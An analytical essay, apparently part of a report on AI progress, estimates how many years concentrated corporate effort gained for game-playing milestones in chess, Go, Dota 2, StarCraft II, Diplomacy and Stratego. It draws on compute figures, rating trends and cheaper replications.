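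### From staff teams to world champions

Progress in 2018 was very fast at first. On 23 April Shivon Zilis, who was working for OpenAI, told Musk that Altman thought the five-player game was going better than expected. That day's version of the program was the first to beat its hand-written opponent. Within about six weeks the program was winning games against semi-professionals.

| Date | Opponents | Result |
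|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2018 (version) | OpenAI staff, around the 46th percentile | One win, one loss |
| 6 June 2018 (version) | Semi-professional team, 99th percentile | Won two of the first three games |
| 5 August 2018 | Five players at the 99.95th percentile, four of them former or current professionals | Won 2–1 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams | Lost in about 51 minutes |
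| August 2018 | A team of Chinese stars | Lost in 45 minutes |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |

The program's one loss on 5 August came after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it, as OpenAI (2018) reported the next day. It had no such handicap when it lost twice at The International later that month. OpenAI acknowledged in *The International 2018* (2018) that its opponents there were far stronger than the team the program had beaten earlier.

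OpenAI needed eight more months to close that gap. It attributes the difference between the losses and the win over OG to eight times as much training compute. It had already put most of the project's computers into training a single program, so it could add compute only by training for longer. The program had played about 10,000 years of Dota 2 by August 2018 and about 45,000 by April 2019, after ten months of training. OpenAI's announcement put the total training compute at 800 petaflop/s-days, and its later paper refined the figure to 770. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost in August.

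More money would have shortened those eight months somewhat, but less than one might think. Berner and colleagues varied how much experience the program learned from at each update. Using eight times as much, which takes roughly eight times the hardware, made early training only about 2.5 times as fast. They suspected that the speedup grows later in training, when the problem becomes harder.

OpenAI also used much of the compute to work out what to build. To avoid starting again each time Valve changed the game or OpenAI changed the program, the team developed techniques it called surgery, which transferred what the old network had learned into a new one, even one of a different size. The team used surgery more than twenty times. After beating OG, it trained a second program from scratch with the final design. This run was possible only because of what the team had learned from the first,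 and it took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original amount. The new program beat the old one in over 98% of games.

### What OpenAI Five didn't do

OpenAI kept the limit of 17 heroes partly because its system didn't learn to play more of them well enough in time. Going from 5 heroes to 18 had hardly slowed training, so OpenAI hoped that adding more wouldn't either, and it spent several weeks training with up to 25. The system played the new heroes at about the 95th percentile of human players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match, and OpenAI didn't have time to find out why. OpenAI thought the problem was solvable, and it may have been, but nobody there went on to show this.

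OpenAI Five also received its information as a list of numbers instead of a picture, so it could check every visible unit at once, while a human has to click around the map. Its average reaction time was 80 milliseconds in June 2018 and 217 milliseconds in the final version, much closer to the typical human time of about 250.

A few days after the OG match, OpenAI let anyone play the program online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, often because they were losing, but without them the win rate is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it. Unlike the duelling bot, it held up reasonably well against a crowd looking for weaknesses.

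OpenAI retired the program from competition that month. No program seems to have beaten top professionals since then in a public Dota 2 match with all the heroes available. The 2019 win is therefore a milestone for a large but restricted part of the game.

The project had a much bigger effect on OpenAI itself, where it helped persuade people to make much larger investments beyond the game. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that right after the 2017 duel Musk said they needed to find far more capital. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, traced the discussion of a for-profit company to the same victory, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*. Both men had an interest in how the court saw that change, but their account fits the emails, in which Altman was asking Microsoft for $300 million within weeks of the match.

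### StarCraft II: a partnership and a league

StarCraft had a longer research history than Dota 2. Since 2010, academics had held annual tournaments for programs that played the original 1998 game, mostly by following hand-written rules. The programs improved against each other but not against experts. In October 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu played four of them, including one from Facebook, and won every game.

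By then DeepMind was working on the sequel, StarCraft II. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, had mentioned StarCraft as a possible next challenge in March 2016, during the Lee Sedol match. That November DeepMind announced a partnership with Blizzard, which makes the game. DeepMind got Blizzard to build a suitable interface, whereas OpenAI had looked for a game that already had one. Blizzard also provided recordings of human games. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, had once been a strong StarCraft player and had worked on the program that won the main academic tournament in 2010.

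When DeepMind and Blizzard released their tools in August 2017, DeepMind's standard learning programs couldn't win a full game against StarCraft II's easiest built-in opponent. Sixteen months later, AlphaStar beat both TLO and MaNa 5–0.

In those December 2018 matches, both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, on a single map, although TLO normally played a different race. AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera. That version had trained for only a week, so its loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped in December.

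For the Grandmaster result, DeepMind tightened the rules. AlphaStar now used a camera view, could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races on the same maps as everyone else. DeepMind first trained it on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then trained a league of 12 programs for 44 days, each using 32 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.

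This can be converted only roughly into petaflop/s-days, the unit used for OpenAI Five. Twelve programs using 32 TPUs each for 44 days makes about 16,900 TPU-days. If a TPU here means one chip, with a top speed of about 0.12 petaflop/s, the total is about 2,000 petaflop/s-days at full speed. Training rarely reaches more than about a third of top speed, which would reduce the total to about 700, almost the same as OpenAI Five. If each TPU was a board with four chips, the total would be four times as high. Either way, the two projects were similar in scale, and they ran at the same time.

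AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games in the final test. Grandmaster is limited to 200 players per region, so it is a very high standard, but still some way from beating the world's best. DeepMind never staged a formal match against a champion under the tighter rules. It came closest with an informal series at Blizzard's convention in November 2019, where AlphaStar won most of its games against Serral, then among the strongest players in the world. Serral was playing on unfamiliar equipment.

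A later program from a Chinese company went further in one respect, beating top professionals at a live event, according to *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020). Whether any program has beaten top professionals at StarCraft II therefore depends on how much one values formal conditions and a full range of races and opponents. DeepMind stopped competing after 2019 and later turned AlphaStar's human game data into a benchmark for other researchers.

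### Diplomacy: the moves first, then the talking

People had been building Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, when Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann wrote one that negotiated in a restricted formal language. Most later work avoided conversation by using a version of the game in which players only submit moves. In 2019 a group in Montreal trained a neural network for this version on more than 150,000 human games, and DeepMind followed with its own program.

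Noam Brown had helped to build the poker program Pluribus before he worked on Diplomacy. His group at Meta, then still called Facebook, was interested in the game because winning requires using ordinary language to cooperate with people when everybody has reasons to lie. When Meta announced Cicero in November 2022, Brown wrote that the team had set out three years earlier towards a goal that seemed like science fiction. The commitment therefore dates from late 2019, and his description suggests that the group didn't think success was close.

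In 2020, Meta published a program that played Diplomacy without conversation and ranked in the top 2% of players on a website for that version of the game. Its later program, Cicero, also conversed with other players, using a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Meta trained the language model on about 40,000 online games containing 12.9 million messages.

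A language model alone could have produced plausible messages with no plan behind them, so Cicero decided what to do before it decided what to say. It started by predicting everybody's moves from the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then looked for better moves that people might still plausibly make. In simplified form, it gave a move a the probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ)

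where τ(a) is how likely a human would be to make the move, u(a) is how well the move is expected to turn out, and λ sets how closely to follow human habits. Suppose that people choose a cautious move 80% of the time and a bold one 20% of the time, and that their values are 0.3 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the program chooses the bold move 23% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it does so 65% of the time.

The result was a planned move for Cicero and a desired move for the other player. The language model wrote a message to fit both. Finally, filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

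Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 40 games, more than 130 per game. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its human opponents. Its anonymity helped it somewhat, as did the five-minute negotiations, which left no time to question it at length.

It's less clear that Cicero won by talking. Wongkamjan and colleagues, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), ran about two dozen further games with people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but it was poor at deception and persuasion, and much of its advantage seems to have come from its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues had shown that a program could negotiate well enough to win, but not that it could negotiate as well as a good human player.

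Meta released the code, and Brown left for OpenAI in 2023. General-purpose language models have since become able to play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy and colleagues gave models a text description of the board and let them negotiate and move. Even a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish a game, and larger models generally did better. The models mostly played one another, so these games don't show how they would have done in Cicero's league. They do show that getting a program to hold a sensible conversation about the game, which Meta found the hardest part of the problem in 2019, no longer requires a dedicated project.

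### Which resource was scarce?

Cicero probably needed far less computing than the other two. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. One pass over 12.9 million messages, with a generous 2,000 tokens of context for each, would take about 5 petaflop/s-days. Initial training on 300 billion tokens of general text, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3, would add 56. The total of 61 leaves out the self-play that trained the planner, but self-play would have had to use about 700 more for Cicero to match OpenAI Five's 770.

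Cicero's team was not especially large either. It had about 25 authors, comparable to the AlphaGo paper's 20, and included experts in game theory and language. Meta's income could have covered such a team many years earlier, but in 2015 the company couldn't have bought, at any reasonable price, a language model that wrote convincing messages about a complicated situation. The limiting factor for Diplomacy was therefore the arrival of good language models, and the project began within a year of OpenAI's GPT-2, one of the first to write coherent paragraphs.

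OpenAI committed computing power to Dota 2, along with the engineers to use it. The learning method was ordinary. A team of ten took less than eight months to build, from scratch, a one-on-one bot that beat a famous professional. Money mattered because it paid for more hardware than university researchers could afford, though far less than Altman had asked Microsoft for.

It is harder to tell how far investment determined the timing of AI's success at StarCraft II. DeepMind had ample hardware, but in August 2017 its programs still could not beat the easiest built-in opponent. It also needed Blizzard's interface and game recordings, and a training league that it had to invent. TPUs would not have been enough without these better ideas, though an academic group with the same ideas would have lacked the TPUs.

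## How many years did concentrated effort gain?

OpenAI reached its milestone in Dota 2, and DeepMind its milestone in StarCraft II, within three years of choosing the game. That doesn't show how many years later they would have done so without a concentrated effort. There are three main ways to estimate this. Chess is the best game to try them on, because its ratings go back decades and ordinary computers eventually beat the champions too.

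### Estimating a date that never happened

One way to estimate the years gained is to extend the trend from before the effort and see when it would have reached the human champion's level. The answer depends on which years the forecaster uses, as Yamashita's extrapolation for Go showed, and on what they think drives the trend. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes two chess papers from 1990 that reached opposite conclusions, although Murray Campbell co-wrote both. One concluded that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". The other, from the group that went on to build IBM's Deep Blue, projected that deeper search would lead to a rating of 3400, far above any human's. Deep Blue ended up somewhere between the two predictions.

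Another way to estimate the gain is to find out when cheap or independent programs reached the same level. This method uses real results, but later developers know that the goal is achievable and often know how someone achieved it, so they may reach it sooner than they would have on their own.

The last way to estimate the years gained is to subtract the effect of the extra hardware. Researchers measure how much a given increase in computing power improves playing strength, then work out how many years of ordinary progress would have produced the same improvement. This method does not account for the project's staff and ideas, so it measures only part of what the laboratory contributed.

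All of these methods also require deciding whose effort to remove. Facebook might have won a few years later if DeepMind alone had stayed away from Go, but the wait would have been longer if every large company had stayed away.

### When ordinary computers caught up with Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes it as a special-purpose supercomputer that a dedicated team had developed over more than a decade. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. IBM retired it soon after the match, so it never played enough games to earn a reliable rating.

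Regan avoided this problem by rating the moves instead of the results. He used a strong later program to judge each move and converted the size of the errors into a rating on the scale used for human players. The table shows his estimates for Deep Blue and some later programs.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Program's score | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3½ out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 |
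| 2000 | Deep Junior | Grandmasters at Dortmund | 4½ out of 9 | 2845 ± 165 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 3055 ± 140 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 2855 ± 275 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | 2985 ± 160 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz | Field of the Mercosur tournament | 9½ out of 10 | 2905 ± 165 |

The later programs were commercial software for general-purpose computers, although some of the machines were unusually powerful ones. Pocket Fritz ran on a phone.

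The gain depends on the milestone. Ordinary computers beat the reigning champion in a match in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue did. They had drawn such a match five years after Deep Blue's win, and they may have played as well as Deep Blue after three, though that last estimate has wide error bars.

The shorter gaps have some support. Deep Blue won by a single point, and Regan rates Kasparov's play in that match at only 2585, far below his usual standard. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) warns that the win doesn't prove Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. It instead dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, passing Kasparov's best rating of 2851. This gives nine years again, but the list rates programs by their games against each other, and Regan points out that such games don't connect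 to the human scale.

Chess is a fairly good test of how many years concentrated effort gained, because later programmers could copy little from Deep Blue. Its advantage came largely from custom chips that nobody else had. PC programmers relied more on search shortcuts, which by Regan's account cut the number of moves a program effectively had to consider at each turn from about six to fewer than two. IBM's project therefore probably gained between three and nine years.

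### A rating list with no jump in 1997

The same Swedish list is the main evidence that progress in chess was steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, and measures each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. The ratings rose in a roughly straight line, with no jump worth ten years or more. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

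That jump had two causes. The Swedish testers replaced some of their 1.2 GHz computers with 2.4 GHz ones, and a new version of Rybka took the lead at the same time. The average program on the list gained 120 points, and the jump was about that much bigger here than on lists that hadn't changed their hardware.

The Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, so its list never included Deep Blue and can't show how far ahead of the trend such special machines were. The list therefore doesn't show that big projects make little difference. One of its few visible jumps also came partly from somebody buying faster computers.

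### From compute to Elo to years

A game AI's strength can jump suddenly over time even if it rises smoothly with compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones used AlphaZero, a method DeepMind developed from AlphaGo to learn entirely from self-play. All the training took only about 500 GPU-hours.

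Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Strength rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether it would spike at some point, as if the program had discovered a key idea. This pattern might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules, although *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar relation in Connect Four and Pentago.

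A smooth curve of this kind has the form

R = a + b · log₁₀ C

where R is the rating, C is the compute and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase buys. If compute grows by g powers of ten every year and better software adds s points a year, the rating rises by b·g + s points a year, in a straight line. Now suppose that one company suddenly uses k times as much compute as everyone else. Its program jumps b · log₁₀ k points above the line, while still lying on the same smooth curve of strength against compute. The jump is worth

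years gained = b · log₁₀ k / (b·g + s)

A larger b makes the jump bigger, but it also speeds up the ordinary trend. If software adds nothing, b cancels out, and the years gained depend only on how far the company's spending is ahead of the usual growth.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Deep Blue's designers had planned on 200 points for the same increase. Over the whole period, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year.

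A hundredfold increase in computing power is two tenfold increases, so it would add 2 × 242 = 484 points, or about 13 years of progress at the trend of 37.6 points a year. For Go, Thompson and colleagues found almost the same effect, 246 points per tenfold increase, but programs improved by 84 points a year, more than twice as fast. The same hundredfold increase is therefore worth only about six years in Go.

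Deep Blue allows a check on this method. A good home PC in the late 1990s could examine roughly 100,000 positions a second, so Deep Blue was about 2,000 times as fast. That is 3.3 tenfold increases in speed, or about 800 points, which would take 21 years at the trend rate. Using the designers' figure of 200 points per tenfold increase, it would take almost 18. Ordinary computers caught up in nine years at most, so the hardware method overestimates the gain by a factor of about two or more.

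Diminishing returns explain part of this. In tests of the chess machine Belle, each extra move of look-ahead added about 200 rating points at first, but less once Belle was already looking more than seven moves ahead.

A bigger problem is that newer programs have both faster hardware and better software. Thompson and colleagues compared different programs from different years, so their 242 points probably include some gains that came from software. They attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment Regan mentions, in which a new program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times as fast. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that hardware advantage was worth 411 points. Software must then have gained at least 41 points a year over the decade, which is more than the whole trend.

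*Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish, a modern program, would play at Deep Blue's level on a 1994 PC, which is another sign of how much software improved. Grace's study of algorithmic progress estimated that software contributed up to as much as hardware. If the two contributed equally, a tenfold increase in hardware alone would be worth about 121 points instead of 242, and Deep Blue's extra speed would be worth about 11 years, much closer to the nine that programmers actually needed.

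### Two Go programs that bend the compute trend

DeepMind's spending on Go also shows up in statistics about AI as a whole. After the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Both used far more compute than other systems of the time. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which held the compute record in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

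The compute used by record-setting systems doubled every seven and a half months. If GPT-3 was on that trend, AlphaGo Zero was about 27 months ahead of it. Their estimated costs differ even more, at $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, though Sevilla and colleagues call such figures rough.

These two programs noticeably change the trend that researchers fit to the data. In Sevilla and colleagues' table of record-setting systems, compute doubles every 8.5 months between 2016 and 2022 when the two programs are included, though the paper's text gives a doubling time of one year. Without them, compute doubles every 7.5 months, and the trend line explains 93% of the variation instead of 66%.

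Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) uses a larger data set and a different definition, covering systems that were among the ten largest when released. It finds that their compute has recently grown 4.2-fold a year without the two Go programs and 3.3-fold with them. Over ten years, this difference would compound to a factor of 11. A forecaster who uses the lower rate is partly extrapolating from how much compute DeepMind used for Go in 2017.

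Even AlphaGo Zero's status as an outlier depends on what counts as training compute. Another Epoch AI table lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 operations, which would not make it an outlier. That figure is about 300 times lower than the comparison with GPT-3 implies, possibly because it leaves out the self-play games, which used most of the computing power.

### What cheaper Go programs can show

Cheaper programs followed AlphaGo fairly quickly. Leela Zero, an open project, spread its training over many people's computers for several years. Facebook's ELF OpenGo reached a similar level much faster, using 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), ELF won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

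Then David Wu of Jane Street, a trading firm, built KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF after training on about 27 GPUs for 19 days. That is a fiftieth of ELF's compute and, by a conservative comparison, about a tenth of Leela Zero's. It is also about a third of the GPU-days DeepMind used to train the original AlphaGo, although Wu's GPUs were newer and faster.

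The savings came from many modest improvements. KataGo searched most moves only briefly, so that it could finish more games, and learned its moves only from the positions it had searched thoroughly. It also learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, which gave it feedback on the areas it had misjudged as well as on the result. When Wu removed the main improvements one at a time, training took between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Multiplying these factors gives a combined speedup of about nine times.

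KataGo appeared three years after the Lee Sedol match, but Wu started from AlphaZero's published method and borrowed an idea from Facebook's darkforest. KataGo therefore shows how quickly the cost fell once everyone knew what to build. If DeepMind had never tried, somebody else would have had to invent the method first, which could have taken much longer than three years. The three-year gap therefore doesn't measure how much time DeepMind gained.

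AlphaGo's success also brought in money that might not otherwise have come. Computer-go.info lists corporate sponsorship among the reasons programs kept improving, and notes that the Japanese company Dwango supported a new version of Zen.

However, publishing a method doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it promptly. DeepMind described AlphaZero in 2017, but Jones notes that programs passed human level at Hex on large boards only in 2020, despite years of attention from researchers.

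Extending the earlier trend gives a somewhat longer estimate for Go. Thompson and colleagues measure that trend, 84 points a year, mostly on the European Go Federation's scale, where one amateur rank is 100 points. At that rate, rivals would have needed roughly four or five years to close AlphaGo's lead of more than three ranks, or more than four when it ran on its cluster. But the trend includes AlphaGo and its successors, so small teams probably improved more slowly and would have taken longer to catch up. However, rivals were already adopting neural networks, which would have shortened the wait.

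The gain is much smaller when estimated by comparing AlphaGo with and without the extra hardware. Moving from one machine to the cluster added 250 points to its published rating. That is about one amateur rank, or a little over a year of progress at the trend rate. Scientific American likewise calls the improvement marginal. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power would have predicted a gain of more than three ranks. In Go, as in chess, their estimate of hardware's effect therefore seems to include some gains that came from better software.

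Most of DeepMind's lead therefore came from people and ideas. Concentrated effort plausibly gained one to five years, or possibly more if nobody else had thought of the value network.

### Games with no trend to extend

Dota 2 has no earlier trend, and no small team seems to have repeated OpenAI's result cheaply, so only the hardware method gives a number. KataGo's training used roughly 20 petaflop/s-days if its GPUs ran at a third of their top speed. OpenAI Five used 770, and the version OpenAI retrained with the final design used 150.

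Suppose that a small team had only enough money for the compute Wu used in 2019, and that the compute this money buys doubles every two years. The team would have to wait about six years to afford the retrained version and about ten to afford the original. The original is the fairer comparison, because the team wouldn't know the final design in advance. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, but nobody knows by how much. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that methods that save compute in Go may not save it in chess, let alone in a video game.

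Another large company might have moved much sooner. The *‘OA5’ directory*, a reading list about OpenAI Five, includes two papers that the Chinese company Tencent published in 2019 and 2020 on learning to play team battle games like Dota 2. The papers show that OpenAI wasn't the only rich company interested in such games. They don't show that Tencent would have beaten the Dota 2 champions, because it was playing a different game and could draw on OpenAI's published work.

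StarCraft II has a better replication. SCC, a program by Wang, Song and colleagues, needed only about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. It appeared roughly a year after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, but its designers could work from DeepMind's description of the training league. A year would have been very fast without that description. AlphaStar cost about as much to train as OpenAI Five, so a small team would have had a similar wait for either.

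For Diplomacy, subtracting hardware makes little sense because good language models were the limiting factor. General-purpose models could play full games by 2025, three years after Cicero, though not necessarily as well. Without Meta's effort, somebody could probably have built a strong program within a few years from an off-the-shelf language model and a planner, if anyone had wanted to.

The table below gives ranges for the years gained, compared with a world where nobody made a comparable effort at the time but research elsewhere continued. The ranges for Dota 2 and StarCraft II are close to guesswork, and their lower ends are for the case where another large company would have started a similar project fairly soon.

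| Game and milestone | Main evidence | Years gained | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Deep Blue, 1997 | Later matches between champions and commercial programs | 3–9 | Fairly high |
| Go: AlphaGo, 2016 | Gap to rival programs, AlphaGo's ratings on smaller machines, KataGo | 1–5 | Moderate |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five, 2019 | Cost of the hardware, Tencent's interest in similar games | 2–10 | Low |
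| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, 2019 | Cost of the hardware, SCC a year later | 2–10 | Low |
| Diplomacy: Cicero, 2022 | Arrival of general-purpose language models | 1–4 | Low |

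## Did laboratories choose games that were already within reach?

Estimates of how much sooner a victory came because a laboratory invested don't explain why the laboratory invested when it did. Companies rarely spend millions on projects they expect to fail. If DeepMind put more people on Go because early results showed that a win was close, technical progress led to both the decision and the win. Anyone who compared the dates of the decision and the win would then credit the decision with progress made before it.

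In all four games, the milestone came within about three years of the laboratory's commitment. Laboratories may commit only when a win is about three years away, but it could also be that commitment produces wins quickly.

### Confounder, mediator or independent cause

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. Feasibility would be a confounder here if better methods and hardware led laboratories to commit to a game and also made winning it possible. The games that laboratories committed to later would then tend to be won later, even if commitment itself made little difference.

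Commitment must make some difference, though, because a program that nobody builds can't win. It may be a mediator, a step through which another cause has its effect. In that case, progress makes a game feasible, a laboratory notices and commits, and the project produces the win. The decision is necessary, but earlier progress determines when it is made.

Commitment is an independent cause to the extent that its date depends on something else, such as a rivalry or a takeover that brings in money. Most real decisions probably depend on both. For a laboratory that doesn't commit too early, the model becomes:

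milestone date = feasibility date + slack + build time

Suppose one game becomes feasible at the start of 2013 and another at the start of 2017, and each takes two years to build. If laboratories commit to each game one year after it becomes feasible, the wins come in 2016 and 2020, and feasibility explains the whole four-year gap. If they instead wait six years to commit to the second game, the second win comes in 2025. Feasibility then explains four years of the nine-year gap, and the longer delay in committing explains the other five.

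So the objection is that slack is short and varies little from game to game. This doesn't undermine the estimates of years gained, which can be large even when there is no slack. But if the objection is right, forecasters can mostly ignore companies' plans and watch the technology.

### Signs that laboratories wait for results

After the Fan Hui match, Brundage argued that AlphaGo's algorithms would probably not have been enough on hardware from ten or twenty years earlier, and that the project had perhaps only recently started to make sense.

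A rough calculation suggests that computing power would have been a much bigger obstacle to training AlphaGo in 1995 than in 2005. The training took about 1,450 GPU-days. If chips double in speed every two years, the same training would have taken about 80 years on 50 chips from 1995. On 50 chips from 2005, it would have taken two and a half years, and a rich company could have cut that to three months by buying 500. The bigger obstacle in 2005 was probably that nobody knew how to train such deep networks well.

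Laboratories also tend to raise their spending in stages. OpenAI asked Microsoft for $300 million of computing only after its one-on-one bot had beaten Dendi. DeepMind's Go project started small and grew as its early networks showed promise.

TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) summarizes an interview with Mallaby, a journalist whose 2026 book is about Hassabis and DeepMind. In it, Mallaby says DeepMind uses "strike teams", an idea Hassabis brought from the video game industry. Researchers normally follow their own ideas, but at a chosen moment management moves everyone onto one shared codebase with a defined goal. DeepMind did this for AlphaGo and again for AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes.

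At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby explained how Hassabis judged whether the time was right for AlphaFold. After two years DeepMind had the best protein-prediction system in the world, and the team's head wanted to declare victory and move on. Hassabis wanted predictions accurate enough for designing medicines, which the team's head called impossible. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings to hear how easily they came up with new things to try. They had plenty of ideas, so he continued the project under a new leader, and it succeeded two years later.

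Hassabis had some reason to be careful. By Mallaby's account, he had killed Elixir, his first company, by demanding too much from its engineers. Digitopoly's *Book review* blames Elixir's downfall on the gap between what Hassabis could imagine and what computers could do, and says that managing this gap became a recurring theme of his career.

Listening for fluency is a way of estimating feasibility, so the story supports the objection. But the estimate was loose. The person running the project had seen the same results and drawn the opposite conclusion. If Hassabis had agreed with him, DeepMind would have stopped halfway, even though the technology was in the same state.

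### Money that came too early

From the mid-1980s, long before Google worked on Go, a Taiwanese foundation set up to promote the game sponsored a yearly computer contest, with extra prizes for programs that could beat people. Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, lists the Ing Prize for beating a top professional in a best-of-seven match as NT$40 million, or about US$1.6 million. The foundation also offered smaller prizes for winning with a handicap.

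Programs won only the four easiest of these prizes. Goliath won with sixteen handicap moves in 1991, and Handtalk won with fourteen and twelve in 1995 and with ten in 1997. In 1998 the organisers' page, computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer*, warned that the top prize was unlikely to be won for at least ten years. The offer expired in 2000. According to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*, that year's champion program, Wulu, lost all three of its games against local youngsters despite receiving a nine-stone handicap.

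The Ing Prize is weaker evidence than it seems of what money could achieve, because it paid only for success. Programmers had to cover their own costs in the meantime, and the best program each year earned its author less than US$10,000. A team of 15 people each earning $150,000 a year would cost $4.5 million in salaries alone over two years, nearly three times the top prize, so even a team that was certain to win might have lost money.

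Japan committed money to its Fifth Generation project before knowing whether it would succeed. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the project in 1982, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) described its aim as building a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project ended in 1992. A New York Times story from that June, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that it had failed to meet many of its goals or to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

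One of its products was a Go program called GOG, which was meant only to play as well as an average human. Nitta and Wong explain in *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications* that GOG imitated human thinking with hand-written knowledge. It grouped the stones into larger structures, proposed moves using twelve kinds of Go knowledge, and played the move with the highest total score. One processor assigned jobs to the others, such as checking whether a group could be captured. GOG ran 5 to 7.5 times as fast with 16 processors as with one, but it was still "considerably weaker than an average player". In the 1992 Ing contest it came fourth, behind three programs that Smart Games credits to individual programmers.

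GOG was only one of seven applications, so it can't have received much of the $417 million. But its designers don't seem to have thought money was the main problem. Nitta and Wong suggested that Go programs might need better ways of representing human knowledge more than they needed faster computers. Go programs did need better knowledge, but they got it by learning from games.

Another of the seven applications simulated protein folding. A well-funded laboratory had therefore taken on both problems that later made DeepMind famous, more than twenty years before DeepMind solved them.

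### Stratego with a large budget and a small one

Two teams with very different budgets have tried to beat the best humans at Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that its program DeepNash had mastered the game and ranked in the all-time top three on Gravon, which it called the world's biggest online Stratego platform.

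Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Most Stratego players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. When DeepNash played at the 2023 world championship, it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The team of six academics built its own program, Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated player in the game's history.

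| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Results against people | 19 wins and 9 losses at the 2023 world championship | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer |

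The DeepNash cost is an estimate based on one designer's memory of how long training took. The Ataraxos figure covers the training run but not salaries or earlier experiments.

Ataraxos learned by self-play, which is especially prone to cycling through the same strategies when pieces are hidden. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues penalised the program for becoming too predictable and limited how much each update could change it. Early in training they used a strong penalty and large updates, and they reduced both as the program improved.

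They then trained a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos sampled many arrangements that fitted what it had seen and, in those positions, simulated play up to 40 moves ahead for each candidate move. It averaged the predicted results, shifted its probabilities towards the better moves, and picked a move. This search took just over a second and added about 120 Elo points.

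DeepNash cost about 500 times as much to train as Ataraxos, but DeepMind's extra money didn't make up for the methods it lacked. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a 500-fold difference equals about 18 years of hardware progress. A team with DeepNash's budget could have afforded to train Ataraxos in about 2007, if it had known how.

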